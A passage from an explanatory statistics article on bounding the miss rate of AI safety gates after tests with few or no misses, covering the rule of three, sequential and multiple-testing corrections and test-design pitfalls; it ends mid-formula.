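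Cai proposed a bound that corrects for skewed distributions and recommended it for general use. In Liu and Kott's comparison, its coverage was close to 95% at most miss rates but fell to 88% at a rate of about 6.5%. At that rate, about one in eight tests of 30 has no misses, so the dip affects buyers assessing a gate with no observed misses.

The mid-P bound counts only half the probability of the observed number of misses. Liu and Kott rate it among the better methods for rates near zero or one, but their formula is undefined when no misses are observed, so they substituted the Clopper-Pearson bound in that case. Their rating therefore doesn't apply to the 0.76% in the table, which comes from solving the mid-P equation directly.

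### Is the exact bound too conservative?

Many statisticians think the Clopper-Pearson method is too cautious. Thulin describes this as the common view in the methodological literature, which has mostly turned to approximate methods whose coverage is near 95% on average. The critics object to cases like that of the 1,000 companies, of which 17 were misled. The companies asked for 95% coverage and got 98.3%, but with higher bounds than they might have had.

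Thulin calculated that the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is, on average, about 1/(2n) further from the true rate than good approximate bounds are. This difference is equivalent to half a miss in n cases, or 0.17 percentage points when n is 300. To a first approximation, it doesn't depend on the true rate or the confidence level.

The argument for using the exact bound despite its conservatism starts from the traditional definition of a confidence level. Agresti and Min (2001) note in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* that this definition requires coverage of at least the stated level at every value of the unknown rate. Average coverage is a reasonable aim for a researcher who will compute thousands of intervals for many different quantities. But a buyer has one gate with one unknown miss rate, and if coverage is 87% at that rate, 97% coverage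 at other rates doesn't help. Thulin says that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason. Scholz, writing about accidents and defects, also prefers them and regards any extra coverage as a bonus.

The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound also cannot be made smaller without losing its 95% coverage guarantee, as long as the bound never decreases when misses increase. Suppose a rule of this kind gives a smaller upper bound than Clopper-Pearson after x misses. A gate whose true miss rate lies between the two bounds will show x misses or fewer in more than 5% of tests, because its rate is below the Clopper-Pearson bound. In all of those tests the rule's bound is below the true rate, so its coverage at that rate is under 95%. Cai's bound, the mid-P bound and Wilson's bound are all smaller than Clopper-Pearson after a test with no misses, so each must break the guarantee for some gates.

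The critics have a stronger case against two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals. For these, the method runs two separate tests at α/2 each, and Agresti and Min show that inverting a single two-sided test is less conservative. Thulin lists several exact intervals that are shorter but have odd properties. With one of them, the 90% interval need not lie inside the 95% interval. These alternatives don't help a buyer who wants only an upper bound.

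If a test of 300 cases finds no misses and a buyer considers the 95% upper bound of 0.99% too high, the buyer can ask for more cases or accept a lower confidence level. At 90% confidence the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.76%, the same as the mid-P bound at a nominal 95%.

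## Zero observed misses and the rule of three

After a clean test, the Clopper-Pearson sum has only one term, the probability that the gate stops all n harmful cases, so the equation for U becomes

$$(1-U)^n = \alpha$$

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

$$U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For gate A's 30 clean cases, this gives the same 9.5% as the beta formula, and it fits in one cell of a spreadsheet.

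### Where the 3 comes from

At 95% confidence, taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives

$$n \ln(1-U) = \ln 0.05 = -2.996$$

When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U. For example, ln 0.99 is −0.01005. Substituting −U for ln(1 − U) gives U ≈ 2.996/n. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives the rule of three: if a test of n cases finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. For the 129 browser environments in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, 3/129 is 2.3%, which matches the exact bound to one decimal place.

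Both approximations raise the bound. The series for −ln(1 − U) is U + U²/2 + U³/3 + …, which is more than U, so U is less than 2.996/n, and 2.996/n is less than 3/n. The rule therefore always gives a buyer a slightly higher bound than the exact one, which is safer than a bound that is too low.

| Cases, no misses | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | Excess of 3/n over the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
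| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last column, a percentage of the exact bound, is about 1.5/n plus 0.14% from rounding 2.996 to 3. The rule gives 300% for one case and 150% for two, which are impossible as miss rates. The exact bounds are 95% and 78%.

The 3 is the expected number of misses at which a test has about a 5% chance of showing no misses. A gate with a miss rate of 3/n would miss three of n cases on average. When misses are rare and a test would show m of them on average, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−m), and e^(−3) is 5.0%. The same calculation gives the sample size needed to observe a rare event. For example, a drug trial needs 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000, according to a BMJ (2017) blog post.

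At other confidence levels the constant is −ln α.

| Confidence level | Constant | Exact bound after 0 misses in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.76% |
| 95% | 3.0 | 0.99% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.52% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 2.28% |

Dividing α by ten adds 2.3 to the constant, so going from 90% to 99% confidence doubles the bound, and going from 99% to 99.9% raises it by another 50%. Unlike the 3, the other constants in the table are rounded down, so in tests of several thousand cases they give a result below the exact bound, by at most about 0.1% of it.

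GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero*, a manual page for the statistics program Prism, notes that Prism calculates its "95%" interval as two-sided even when the count is zero, so the upper end is a 97.5% bound.

### How the bound behaves

A clean test of any length leaves the bound above zero, because α^(1/n) is below 1 for every n. The bound after a clean test depends only on n and α, so a perfect gate and a poor gate that missed nothing by chance have the same bound for the same n and α.

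When a test has no misses, doubling the number of cases halves the bound. Tests of 300, 600 and 1,200 cases give bounds of about 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%. Extra cases lower the bound most when the test is small. Adding 100 cases to a test of 100 lowers it by about 1.5 percentage points, while adding 100 to a test of 900 lowers it by only about 0.03.

A single miss raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.74/n, so a test of 300 cases with one miss gives the same bound as a test of about 190 cases with none. A seller who persuades the buyer not to count one miss therefore lowers the bound as much as running nearly 60% more cases would. The buyer can guard against this by defining what counts as a miss before the test starts.

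### How the rule spread in medicine

Clopper and Pearson's method of 1934 already covered the case of zero events, but the short version became popular through medicine, where doctors often report that a complication has never happened to their patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, cite two early sources for it: a 1981 note by Louis, and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

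The 1983 article gives the example of a contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, which is 12 times the standard agent's rate of 0.15%. The report is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer, since a group of 167 patients given the standard agent would have a 78% chance of having no serious reactions.

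Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgery. Keyhole operations were booming, and surgeons were claiming series with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues took well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder, none of which mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that calling keyhole appendectomy "the method of choice" based on a single study was premature or even irresponsible.

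By the rule of three, a bound of 12 in 100 corresponds to about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for more than 30 patients, but the exact bound for 25 is 11.3%, so the difference here is small. They also point out that a high bound from a small series doesn't mean the risk is higher, and the same applies to gate A.

### Corrections for short tests

Several statisticians have adjusted the rule to make it more accurate for small n. In 1997 Jovanovic and Levy suggested 3/(n + 1). Their derivation, as Winkler and colleagues describe it, is Bayesian and treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test. The result also approximates the exact Clopper-Pearson bound well and is never below it. For 10 cases it gives 27.3%, compared with the exact 25.9%.

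Jovanovic and Levy also gave a more general version, 3/(n + b), in which b is larger if low miss rates seemed more plausible before testing. The exact bound changes as if b more cases had been run without a miss. A buyer who finds this version in a seller's report should ask how the seller chose b.

Browne (2002) and Eddings (2002) each wrote a letter in response to Winkler and colleagues' article. Browne objected that 3/n is too high by 20% or more when there are fewer than nine cases, and proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which he had found by a simple search. This formula is within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more cases, but it is slightly too low for 4 to about 135 cases, so it loses the original rule's safety margin. Adding 1.5 instead of 1.7 keeps the estimate above the exact bound for every n, and by less than 1% for 10 or more cases.

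Browne's letter also gives the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), using the confidence level where α (0.05) should be. Winkler and colleagues corrected this in their reply. The mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet and hard to notice. For 300 cases with no misses, the wrong formula gives an upper bound of 0.017% instead of 0.99%.

In the same reply, Winkler and colleagues argued against simple rules altogether. They wrote that people have computers and no longer need formulas they can remember, and should learn the underlying concepts instead. A spreadsheet does compute the exact bound as easily as 3/n, but the rule is still useful in a meeting, where a buyer who hears "no misses in 50 cases" can work out an upper bound of 6% in their head (the exact bound is 5.8%).

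### Misreadings of 3/n

Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the "maximum risk". The phrase is too strong, because a gate that misses 1.5% of harmful cases still has about a 1% chance of missing none in a test of 300. Readers may also mistake 3/n for an estimate of the miss rate, although lower rates make a test with no misses much more likely. A gate that misses 0.1% of harmful cases has a 74% chance of missing none of the 300, compared with 5% for a gate that misses 1%.

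Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object to using a worst case where a comparison needs a best estimate. In one example, a hospital had two serious incidents in about 500 feeding tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then required a radiology consultant to check an X-ray after each insertion, and the next 125 insertions had no serious incidents. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% for the new procedure, six times the old rate. Comparing that bound with the old observed rate gives little evidence about which procedure is safer. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as an estimate after zero events, which gives 0.32% here, and they take this as a sign that the risk has fallen.

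The estimate 2/(5n) summarizes the likely risk better than 3/n, but it doesn't show that the X-ray check worked. Under the old procedure, 125 insertions in a row would have gone well 61% of the time. The estimate also drops below 0.4% after any clean run of more than 100 insertions, even if the new procedure is no better than the old one. A buyer who replaces one gate with another and then sees no misses for a while could likewise wrongly conclude that the new gate is better.

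Treating the bound as an estimate can make a danger look smaller than it is. Winkler and colleagues describe the case of Smith, a co-author, whose newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive result in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 on the test's false-positive rate. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, so using the bound as the false-positive rate gives a probability of only about 2% that she had it. The probability is this low because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be false. Using the observed rate of zero instead gives a probability of 100%. After consulting medical experts about the test, Winkler and colleagues put the probability at 5.3%.

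The bound also doesn't give the probability that a particular gate's miss rate is at or below it, as the example of the 1,000 vendors showed. That probability depends on the miss rates of the gates on offer. If every gate missed 5% of harmful cases, the 2.95% bound from a clean test of 100 cases would always be too low. If half the gates missed 5% and the other half 0.1%, the same bound would hold for more than 99% of the gates with clean tests.

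To describe the single result, Eddings suggests saying that the clean test is 20 times as probable with a perfect gate as with a gate whose miss rate equals the 95% bound. This is because a perfect gate is certain to have a clean test, while a gate at the bound has a 5% chance of one. Eddings gives 8 and 32 as the usual choices for this ratio, and using them would change the rule's constant from 3 to about 2.1 or 3.5.

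People also misread the rule as a forecast of the next n cases. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) use similar wording in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, where they warn that after no events among n patients, it is quite possible to see three among another n. The warning is fair, but it doesn't mean a buyer should expect three misses. A gate with a miss rate of exactly 3/n would average three misses in the next n cases, but a much better gate could also have had no misses in the test and might have none in the next n cases.

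Forecasting the number of misses in the next n cases requires a separate calculation. Suppose the n test cases and the next n cases together contain five misses. Under the binomial model, each miss is equally likely to fall in either batch, so the chance that all five fall in the second is about 1 in 32, or 3%. With four misses, it is about 1 in 16, or 6%. The upper limit for the next n cases is therefore four misses at 95% confidence. A gate may screen far more cases in use than in its test. After no misses in 300 test cases, a gate with a miss rate at the 95% bound would let through nearly 1,000 of 100,000 harmful requests.

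### When the list of cases is finite

The binomial model suits a population with no fixed size, such as all the harmful requests that customers might send. Sometimes the buyer cares about a fixed list, for example 1,000 attack prompts from past incidents that must not work again. Suppose that the list has N prompts, the gate would miss M of them, and a tester draws n at random without repeats. The number of misses then follows the hypergeometric distribution, and the probability of a clean test is

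$$P(X=0) = \binom{N-M}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The first bracket counts the samples that contain none of the M prompts, and the second counts all possible samples. The 95% upper bound on M is the largest M for which this probability is above 5%. Dividing this bound by N gives the bound on the miss rate.

| Prompts tested out of 1,000, no misses | Hypergeometric 95% bound | Binomial 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
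| 100 | 2.8% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 0.99% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 0.60% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.30% |

The two bounds are close when the tester tries only a small part of the list. The gap between them grows as the test covers more of it, because any prompts the gate would miss must be among those still untested. At 500 prompts, the arithmetic is the same as in the forecast. If there were five such prompts, the test would leave out all of them about one time in 32, so the bound is four prompts in 1,000.

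A full census with no misses gives a bound of zero and makes it certain that the miss rate is zero, since even one prompt that gets through would have shown up. The 95% bound reaches zero a little earlier, after 950 of the 1,000 prompts, because a single bad prompt would be among the 50 untested ones only 5% of the time.

Even then, the gate must always give the same verdict on the same prompt. A fixed rule does, but a language model acting as judge may stop a prompt on one run and pass it on the next, so one run without misses doesn't show that the gate will always stop every prompt on the list. The zero also applies only to the prompts on the list. If the buyer wants to know about attacks that nobody has written yet, the list is at best a sample, and the binomial bound of 0.30% applies, provided that the new attacks resemble the old ones.

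### The formula in proposed AI audits

Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, use the formula for a clean test in a proposed audit of software that flags documents as possibly AI-generated. They want to limit false alarms, in which the software flags a human author. If the software flags none of the n human-written documents in an audit, the upper bound on its false alarm rate is 1 − α^(1/n). A 95% bound below 0.1% therefore requires at least 2,995 documents, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

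For this result to hold, Mandap and colleagues require the auditor to fix both the software and the size of the audit before seeing any outcomes, and to use documents independent of those used to build the software. An auditor who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different method. Documents that share an author may not count as independent cases. Mandap and colleagues also say that the limit is neither a probability for the true rate nor a prediction that no errors will occur. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't report an audit.

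Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, uses the formula to decide when software may process invoices and bank statements without human review. A lost minus sign in these documents matters far more than a misspelled word, but a high average score can hide such an error. Lonkar therefore proposes a separate limit on the rate of each kind of critical error, such as wrong amounts or account numbers. The software qualifies only if the upper bound on each rate is within its limit.

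Lonkar proves that the bound stays above zero when a test finds no errors, and gets the same figure of 2,995 cases for a limit of 0.1%. This proposal is also theoretical. Lonkar calls the figure an illustration because pages from the same bank statement are not independent cases, and showing that several limits hold at once requires more evidence.

Lonkar lists seven kinds of critical error as examples. For 95% confidence that the bounds on all seven error rates hold, a Bonferroni correction gives each bound an α of 0.05/7, which raises the constant in the rule of three from 3 to 4.9. With 3,000 clean cases for each kind of error, each bound would be 0.16% instead of 0.1%. The same correction applies if a buyer wants separate bounds on a safety gate's miss rate for seven kinds of attack.

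## How many cases to test, and what to do when a miss appears

Before a test starts, the buyer fixes a tolerated miss rate, written p0, which is the highest miss rate the buyer will accept. The test has to be long enough that a clean result brings the upper bound down to p0, which means that (1 − p0)^n must be no more than α. Solving for n gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

Rounding up to a whole number gives these test lengths:

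| Tolerated miss rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more test cases, while dividing the tolerated miss rate p0 by ten requires ten times as many.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared these sizes with eight public test suites for AI models. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% bound, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for a 0.1% bound. AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 harmful prompts, would give a clean result 59% of the time for a model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of such prompts, and the same arithmetic applies to a gate.

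Showing that one gate is better than another takes far more cases than showing that a gate is good enough. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts for each of two systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A buyer who is replacing an old gate and only needs to know that the new one has a miss rate below 1% can avoid most of that testing.

### Plans that allow for misses

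The formula limits the buyer's risk of accepting a bad gate, but a good gate can still fail the test by chance. If the buyer's limit is 1% and the test requires 299 cases without a miss, a gate with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74% chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, its miss rate would have to be below 0.017%, or about 1/58 of the limit.

A longer test can allow a few misses and still give the buyer the same protection. For each number of allowed misses, the required n is the smallest that keeps the Clopper-Pearson bound at or below p0. The table shows four such plans for a 1% limit at 95% confidence, and the chance that gates with various true miss rates pass each one.

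| Misses allowed | Cases | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 93% | 46% |

A gate with a 1% miss rate has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of these plans, so the choice between them matters mostly to the seller. For a gate with a 0.1% miss rate, which meets the limit, the 174 extra cases in the second plan cut the chance of failing from 26% to 8%. A gate with a 0.5% miss rate also meets the limit, but it would fail each of the four plans more than half the time, so its seller needs a much longer test.

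Each row of the table gives three points on a power curve, which plots the chance of passing against the true rate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive such curves, and exact tests for any number of trials, for a closely related problem. A developer wants to claim that a model can't do something dangerous, or at least that it succeeds in less than a share p0 of attempts. Each success counts against that claim, just as a miss counts against a gate. The paper applies the tests to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

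One miss in a long test can be evidence for a lower miss rate. Kaur calculates how much one harmful output in 520 prompts should shift belief between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. The result is about seven times as probable at 0.5%, because a system at 1% would be expected to produce about five harmful outputs. A test with no harmful outputs would have been about 14 times as probable at 0.5%. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, however, one harmful output favors the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

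### Extending the test after a miss

Suppose the buyer and seller agree to require no misses in 299 cases, and the gate misses one. The seller points out that a plan with 473 cases allows one miss, and offers to run another 174. Allowing this extension gives a gate with a 1% miss rate a 7.6% chance of passing, although each plan on its own keeps that chance to no more than 5%. The gate has a 4.95% chance of missing none of the first 299 cases. It also has a 15% chance of missing exactly one of them, followed by a 17% chance of missing none of the next 174, which adds 2.6 percentage points.

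If a second miss leads to another extension, to 628 cases, the figure rises to 9.3%, and a further extension to 773 raises it to 10.7%. Moving to the next plan after every miss is equivalent to recomputing the bound after each case and stopping as soon as it falls to 1%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that a tester who keeps checking a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis under test were true) will eventually reject the hypothesis even if it is true. Here the hypothesis is that the gate misses 1% of harmful cases, and rejecting it means buying the gate, so with no limit on the number of cases the buyer would eventually buy a gate that misses 1%.

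The tester can extend a test after a miss if the calculation includes the extension from the start. For example, the buyer could accept the gate if the first 330 cases have no misses. If they have exactly one, the buyer could extend the test to 547 cases in total and accept if no second miss appears. A gate with a 1% miss rate then has a 4.99% chance of passing, while a gate with a 0.1% miss rate has a 91% chance and needs about 380 cases on average. Under the fixed plan that allows one miss, the 0.1% gate passes 92% of the time, but the test takes 473 cases unless the tester stops at a second miss.

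### Retaking the test

A seller whose gate fails may ask to start again with 299 new cases. If the seller can take the test up to three times, a gate with a 1% miss rate has a 14% chance of passing at least once, and with up to ten attempts the chance is 40%. If the gate eventually passes, a buyer who sees only the last attempt sees no misses in 299 cases and calculates the same 1% bound as if the gate had passed the first time.

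As with selection among several sellers, the buyer can fix this by dividing α by the number of attempts. With three attempts, each requires 408 cases with no misses. A gate with a 1% miss rate then has a 4.9% chance of passing at least one attempt, and a gate with a 0.1% miss rate has a 96% chance. The buyer and seller have to agree on the number of attempts before the first one. If the seller tests the gate privately on similar cases and submits it only after a run with no misses, the correction doesn't count those private attempts.

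### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A tester may not know in advance when to stop, for example because harmful cases arrive slowly or each one takes a day of an expert's time. A confidence sequence gives an upper bound after every case, and in at least 95% of tests every one of those bounds is at or above the true miss rate. The tester can therefore look at the bound as often as they like and stop for any reason.

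One way to build such a rule is to treat the test as a series of bets, an approach that Zhou and colleagues apply to audits of AI systems. A skeptic bets against the claim that the gate's miss rate is p0 or higher, starting with a stake of 1. The skeptic first picks a lower miss rate, p1, that the gate might plausibly have. After each case, the stake is multiplied by

$$\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \text{ if the gate stops the case, or } \frac{p_1}{p_0} \text{ if it misses}$$

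If the true miss rate is exactly p0, the average of these two factors, weighted by how often each occurs, is (1 − p1) + p1 = 1. The bet is therefore fair, and with a worse gate the skeptic loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The buyer can therefore accept the gate as soon as the stake reaches 20, and will accept a gate whose miss rate is p0 or higher at most 5% of the time.

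With p0 at 1% and p1 at 0.1%, each stop raises the stake by about 0.9% and each miss cuts it by 90%. The table compares the number of cases this takes with the number the fixed plans take.

| Misses so far | Fixed plan | Betting test | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 | 11% |
| 1 | 473 | 587 | 24% |
| 2 | 628 | 842 | 34% |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 | 42% |

Being able to stop at any time therefore takes few extra cases if no misses appear, and more with each miss. But the test also saves cases by stopping early when there are few misses. It needs about 445 cases on average to pass a gate with a true miss rate of 0.1%, and will eventually pass that gate if the tester has enough cases. The fixed plan that passes this gate 99% of the time takes 773 cases. The betting test might never end on a bad gate, so the buyer should set a maximum length, which can only lower the chance of accepting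 a bad gate.

The betting test is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a sequential procedure from the same test and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test when the dangerous capability is absent. Sequential testing saves cases only relative to fixed tests long enough to tolerate some misses, like the one with 773 cases. It can't shorten the minimum clean test, because no valid procedure with a 1% limit can accept after fewer than 299 clean cases. A gate that misses 1% of cases has more than a 5% chance of getting through a shorter run without a miss.

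So far the skeptic has bet against only one miss rate. To get an upper bound after every case, the tester can run a separate bet against each possible miss rate and take the highest rate not yet ruled out. The tester also has to replace the single p1 with a spread of rates, as in the confidence sequences of the statistician Herbert Robbins, which *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) examines. If the spread gives equal weight to every rate from 0 to 100%, a clean test takes 984 cases to reach a bound of 1%, because the skeptic wastes most of the money on rates that no serious gate would have. Concentrating the weight on low rates, with an average of 0.1%, reduces this to 327 cases.

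Some general-purpose sequences are much more expensive. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide when a language model's failure rate on a prompt is low enough. It samples answers until the observed failure rate plus a margin falls below the target (or until the rate minus the margin exceeds it). For a 95% guarantee, the margin is

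$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/0.05\big)}{2n}}$$

With no failures, this margin takes about 32,300 samples to shrink to 1%, over a hundred times as many as the fixed test needs. This is partly because the sequence is two-sided, but mostly because the margin, like Hoeffding's, is the same for all failure rates. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) says one gives up "not much" for a bound that holds at all times, but it compares its sequences with a fixed Hoeffding interval on a population in which half the items are ones. A buyer of a good gate, which rarely misses, is in a very different situation.

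A confidence sequence lets the tester choose when to stop, but the cases still have to be random draws from the population of interest. If the tester uses earlier results to pick harder cases, the proportion of misses among them no longer estimates the average miss rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore use their adaptive audits to look for groups of inputs that a system handles badly, and make no claim about its average performance.

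### Testing a repaired gate

When a gate misses a case, the seller will usually want to repair the gate. The classifier in the first example missed 6 of 300 harmful requests. Suppose the seller adds those six requests to a blocklist and runs the same 300 again. The gate now stops all 300, which gives an apparent upper bound of 0.99% on the miss rate. But customers are unlikely to send exactly those six requests, so if the true miss rate was 2% before the repair, it is still about 2%.

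The calculation fails because the test cases influenced the gate. The binomial model requires cases drawn without regard to which ones the gate can handle, and the seller built the repaired gate to handle these cases. The 294 requests that the classifier stopped the first time can't be reused as evidence either, since the seller chose the repair knowing that they were in the test. A new bound requires new cases, though the old ones can still show whether the repair worked and whether the gate now misses things it used to stop.

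If the repair can only add stops, as a blocklist does, the repaired gate can't miss more than the original. The first test's bound of 3.9%, with all six misses counted, therefore still holds. A retrained classifier may let through requests that the old one stopped, so the bound may not hold after retraining.

Developers often find and repair failures throughout testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) propose a bound for this situation in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. It counts only new kinds of failure and puts an upper limit on the probability that the next case will produce another. That probability can't rise during testing, because a kind of failure is no longer new once the developer has seen it. The bound is a confidence sequence built from bets, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the bound falls below a chosen threshold.

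The question is closely related to one in ecology, where a naturalist wants to know the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. The classic answer, the Good-Turing estimate, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. On a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, Li and colleagues' bounds were lower than both a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated looks and an uncorrected version that is valid only for a single look.

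The developer of a safety gate has to decide what counts as the same kind of miss. Under one definition that Li and colleagues suggest, a failure is new if the existing repairs wouldn't prevent it. The bound can then cover the repaired gate's misses, provided that each repair works and doesn't cause new misses elsewhere. Under a looser definition, such as counting a failure as the same kind if it is similar to an earlier one, the bound doesn't limit how often the known kinds will still get through. A buyer who wants a bound on the final gate's miss rate can still get one by testing that gate, unchanged, on new cases.

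### Several claims at once

A buyer may want separate bounds for several kinds of attack, or a seller may try several thresholds and keep the best. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of bounds, m, so the length of a clean test becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\alpha/m)}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

The number of cases needed grows only logarithmically with the number of claims. For a limit of 1%, a test with no misses needs 299 cases for one claim, 528 for ten, and 757 for a hundred. Claims about different thresholds can all use the same cases, but if the ten claims are about different kinds of attack, each kind needs its own 528 cases, or 5,280 in total.

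*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) divides α among 315 rules for deciding when to accept an image classifier's answer and when to pass the image to a person. The rules are all the combinations of five ways of scoring confidence, 21 thresholds and three sample sizes. Each rule gets an α of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016, which raises the number of cases without a miss needed for a 5% upper bound on the miss rate from 59 to 171.

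As in Zhou and Wang's study of selective classification, n is the number of images that a rule accepts, and the bound is on the error rate among them. With 250 labeled images, the best rules accepted 178 and made no errors on them, which gave a bound of 4.80%. If one of these rules had been the only candidate from the start, the bound would have been 1.7% for the same result. On 10,000 new images, these rules accepted about 7,080 and got 46 of them (0.65%) wrong.

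The division works even though the 315 rules share images and often agree, because the chance that at least one bound fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are related. It requires the list of rules to be complete before the tester sees any results, and Gogulapati says that any change prompted by the results needs fresh data. The experiment used one dataset and one trained network, and despite its name, it didn't test what happens when the images change.

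If a test has too few cases, no way of dividing α will make its upper bound low enough. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, tested a system that recommends an action for a medical image. They defined a serious error as recommending a harmful action for a severe case, such as routine follow-up for skin cancer, so the error rate has the same form as a miss rate. The system made no such errors in 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma. After a correction for roughly 1,350 tests, the upper bound was 21.6%, too high to support a claim that the error rate for that cancer was below 5%. Without any correction, the bound would have been 6.9%, still above 5%. Li and Yu also warn that a tester who adds new candidates after seeing the first ones fail needs a new argument that the bounds are valid.

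Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn against dividing α only by the number of categories with no events. Suppose a tester runs n cases of each of ten kinds of attack, and the gate's true miss rate is just above 3/n for every kind. In nearly a third of such tests, exactly one kind will show no misses. A tester who then makes no correction, because only one kind had no misses, will report a bound of 3/n, which is always below the true rate. Dividing α by all ten gives a bound of about 5.3/n. Colombi and colleagues also find somewhat lower bounds that use the other counts without losing coverage, but computing them takes more than changing the divisor.

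A buyer who will accept the gate only if it passes for every kind of attack doesn't need to divide α among the kinds. If the miss rate is above the limit for even one kind, the gate has at most a 5% chance of passing that part of the test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing the whole. The difficulty is again for the seller, because a gate that misses 0.1% of every kind has only a 12% chance of no misses on seven separate tests of 299 cases. Plans that allow a miss or two therefore become more important.

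### Very low tolerated rates

At a tolerated rate of 0.01%, an ordinary test needs nearly 30,000 harmful cases, almost all of which an acceptable gate will stop. Importance sampling is meant to make better use of the cases by testing mostly where failures are likely. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a three-step method for machines such as drones and autonomous ships. First, the tester fits a statistical model to simulated runs to identify conditions that seem to cause failures. Then the tester draws part of the sample from those conditions and the rest from normal operation. Finally, the tester weights each result to correct for the excess of risky conditions in the sample.

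Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the mathematics. If f(x) is the probability of condition x in normal operation, g(x) is its probability in the targeted sample, and s is the share of cases from the targeted sample, then the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{s\,g(x) + (1-s)\,f(x)} \le \frac{1}{1-s}$$

Suppose that 1% of harmful requests are in an unusual code, and that a gate misses 5% of these and nothing else, for an overall miss rate of 0.05%. An ordinary test of 1,000 cases would contain about ten coded requests and would probably show no misses. If half the cases are drawn only from coded requests and the other half from the ordinary mix, the test will contain about 505 coded requests and show about 25 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.01/0.505, or 0.0198, so together they count as half a miss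 in 1,000 cases, which is the correct 0.05%.

Weighted misses no longer follow the binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive another bound for N cases, which at confidence 1 − α is

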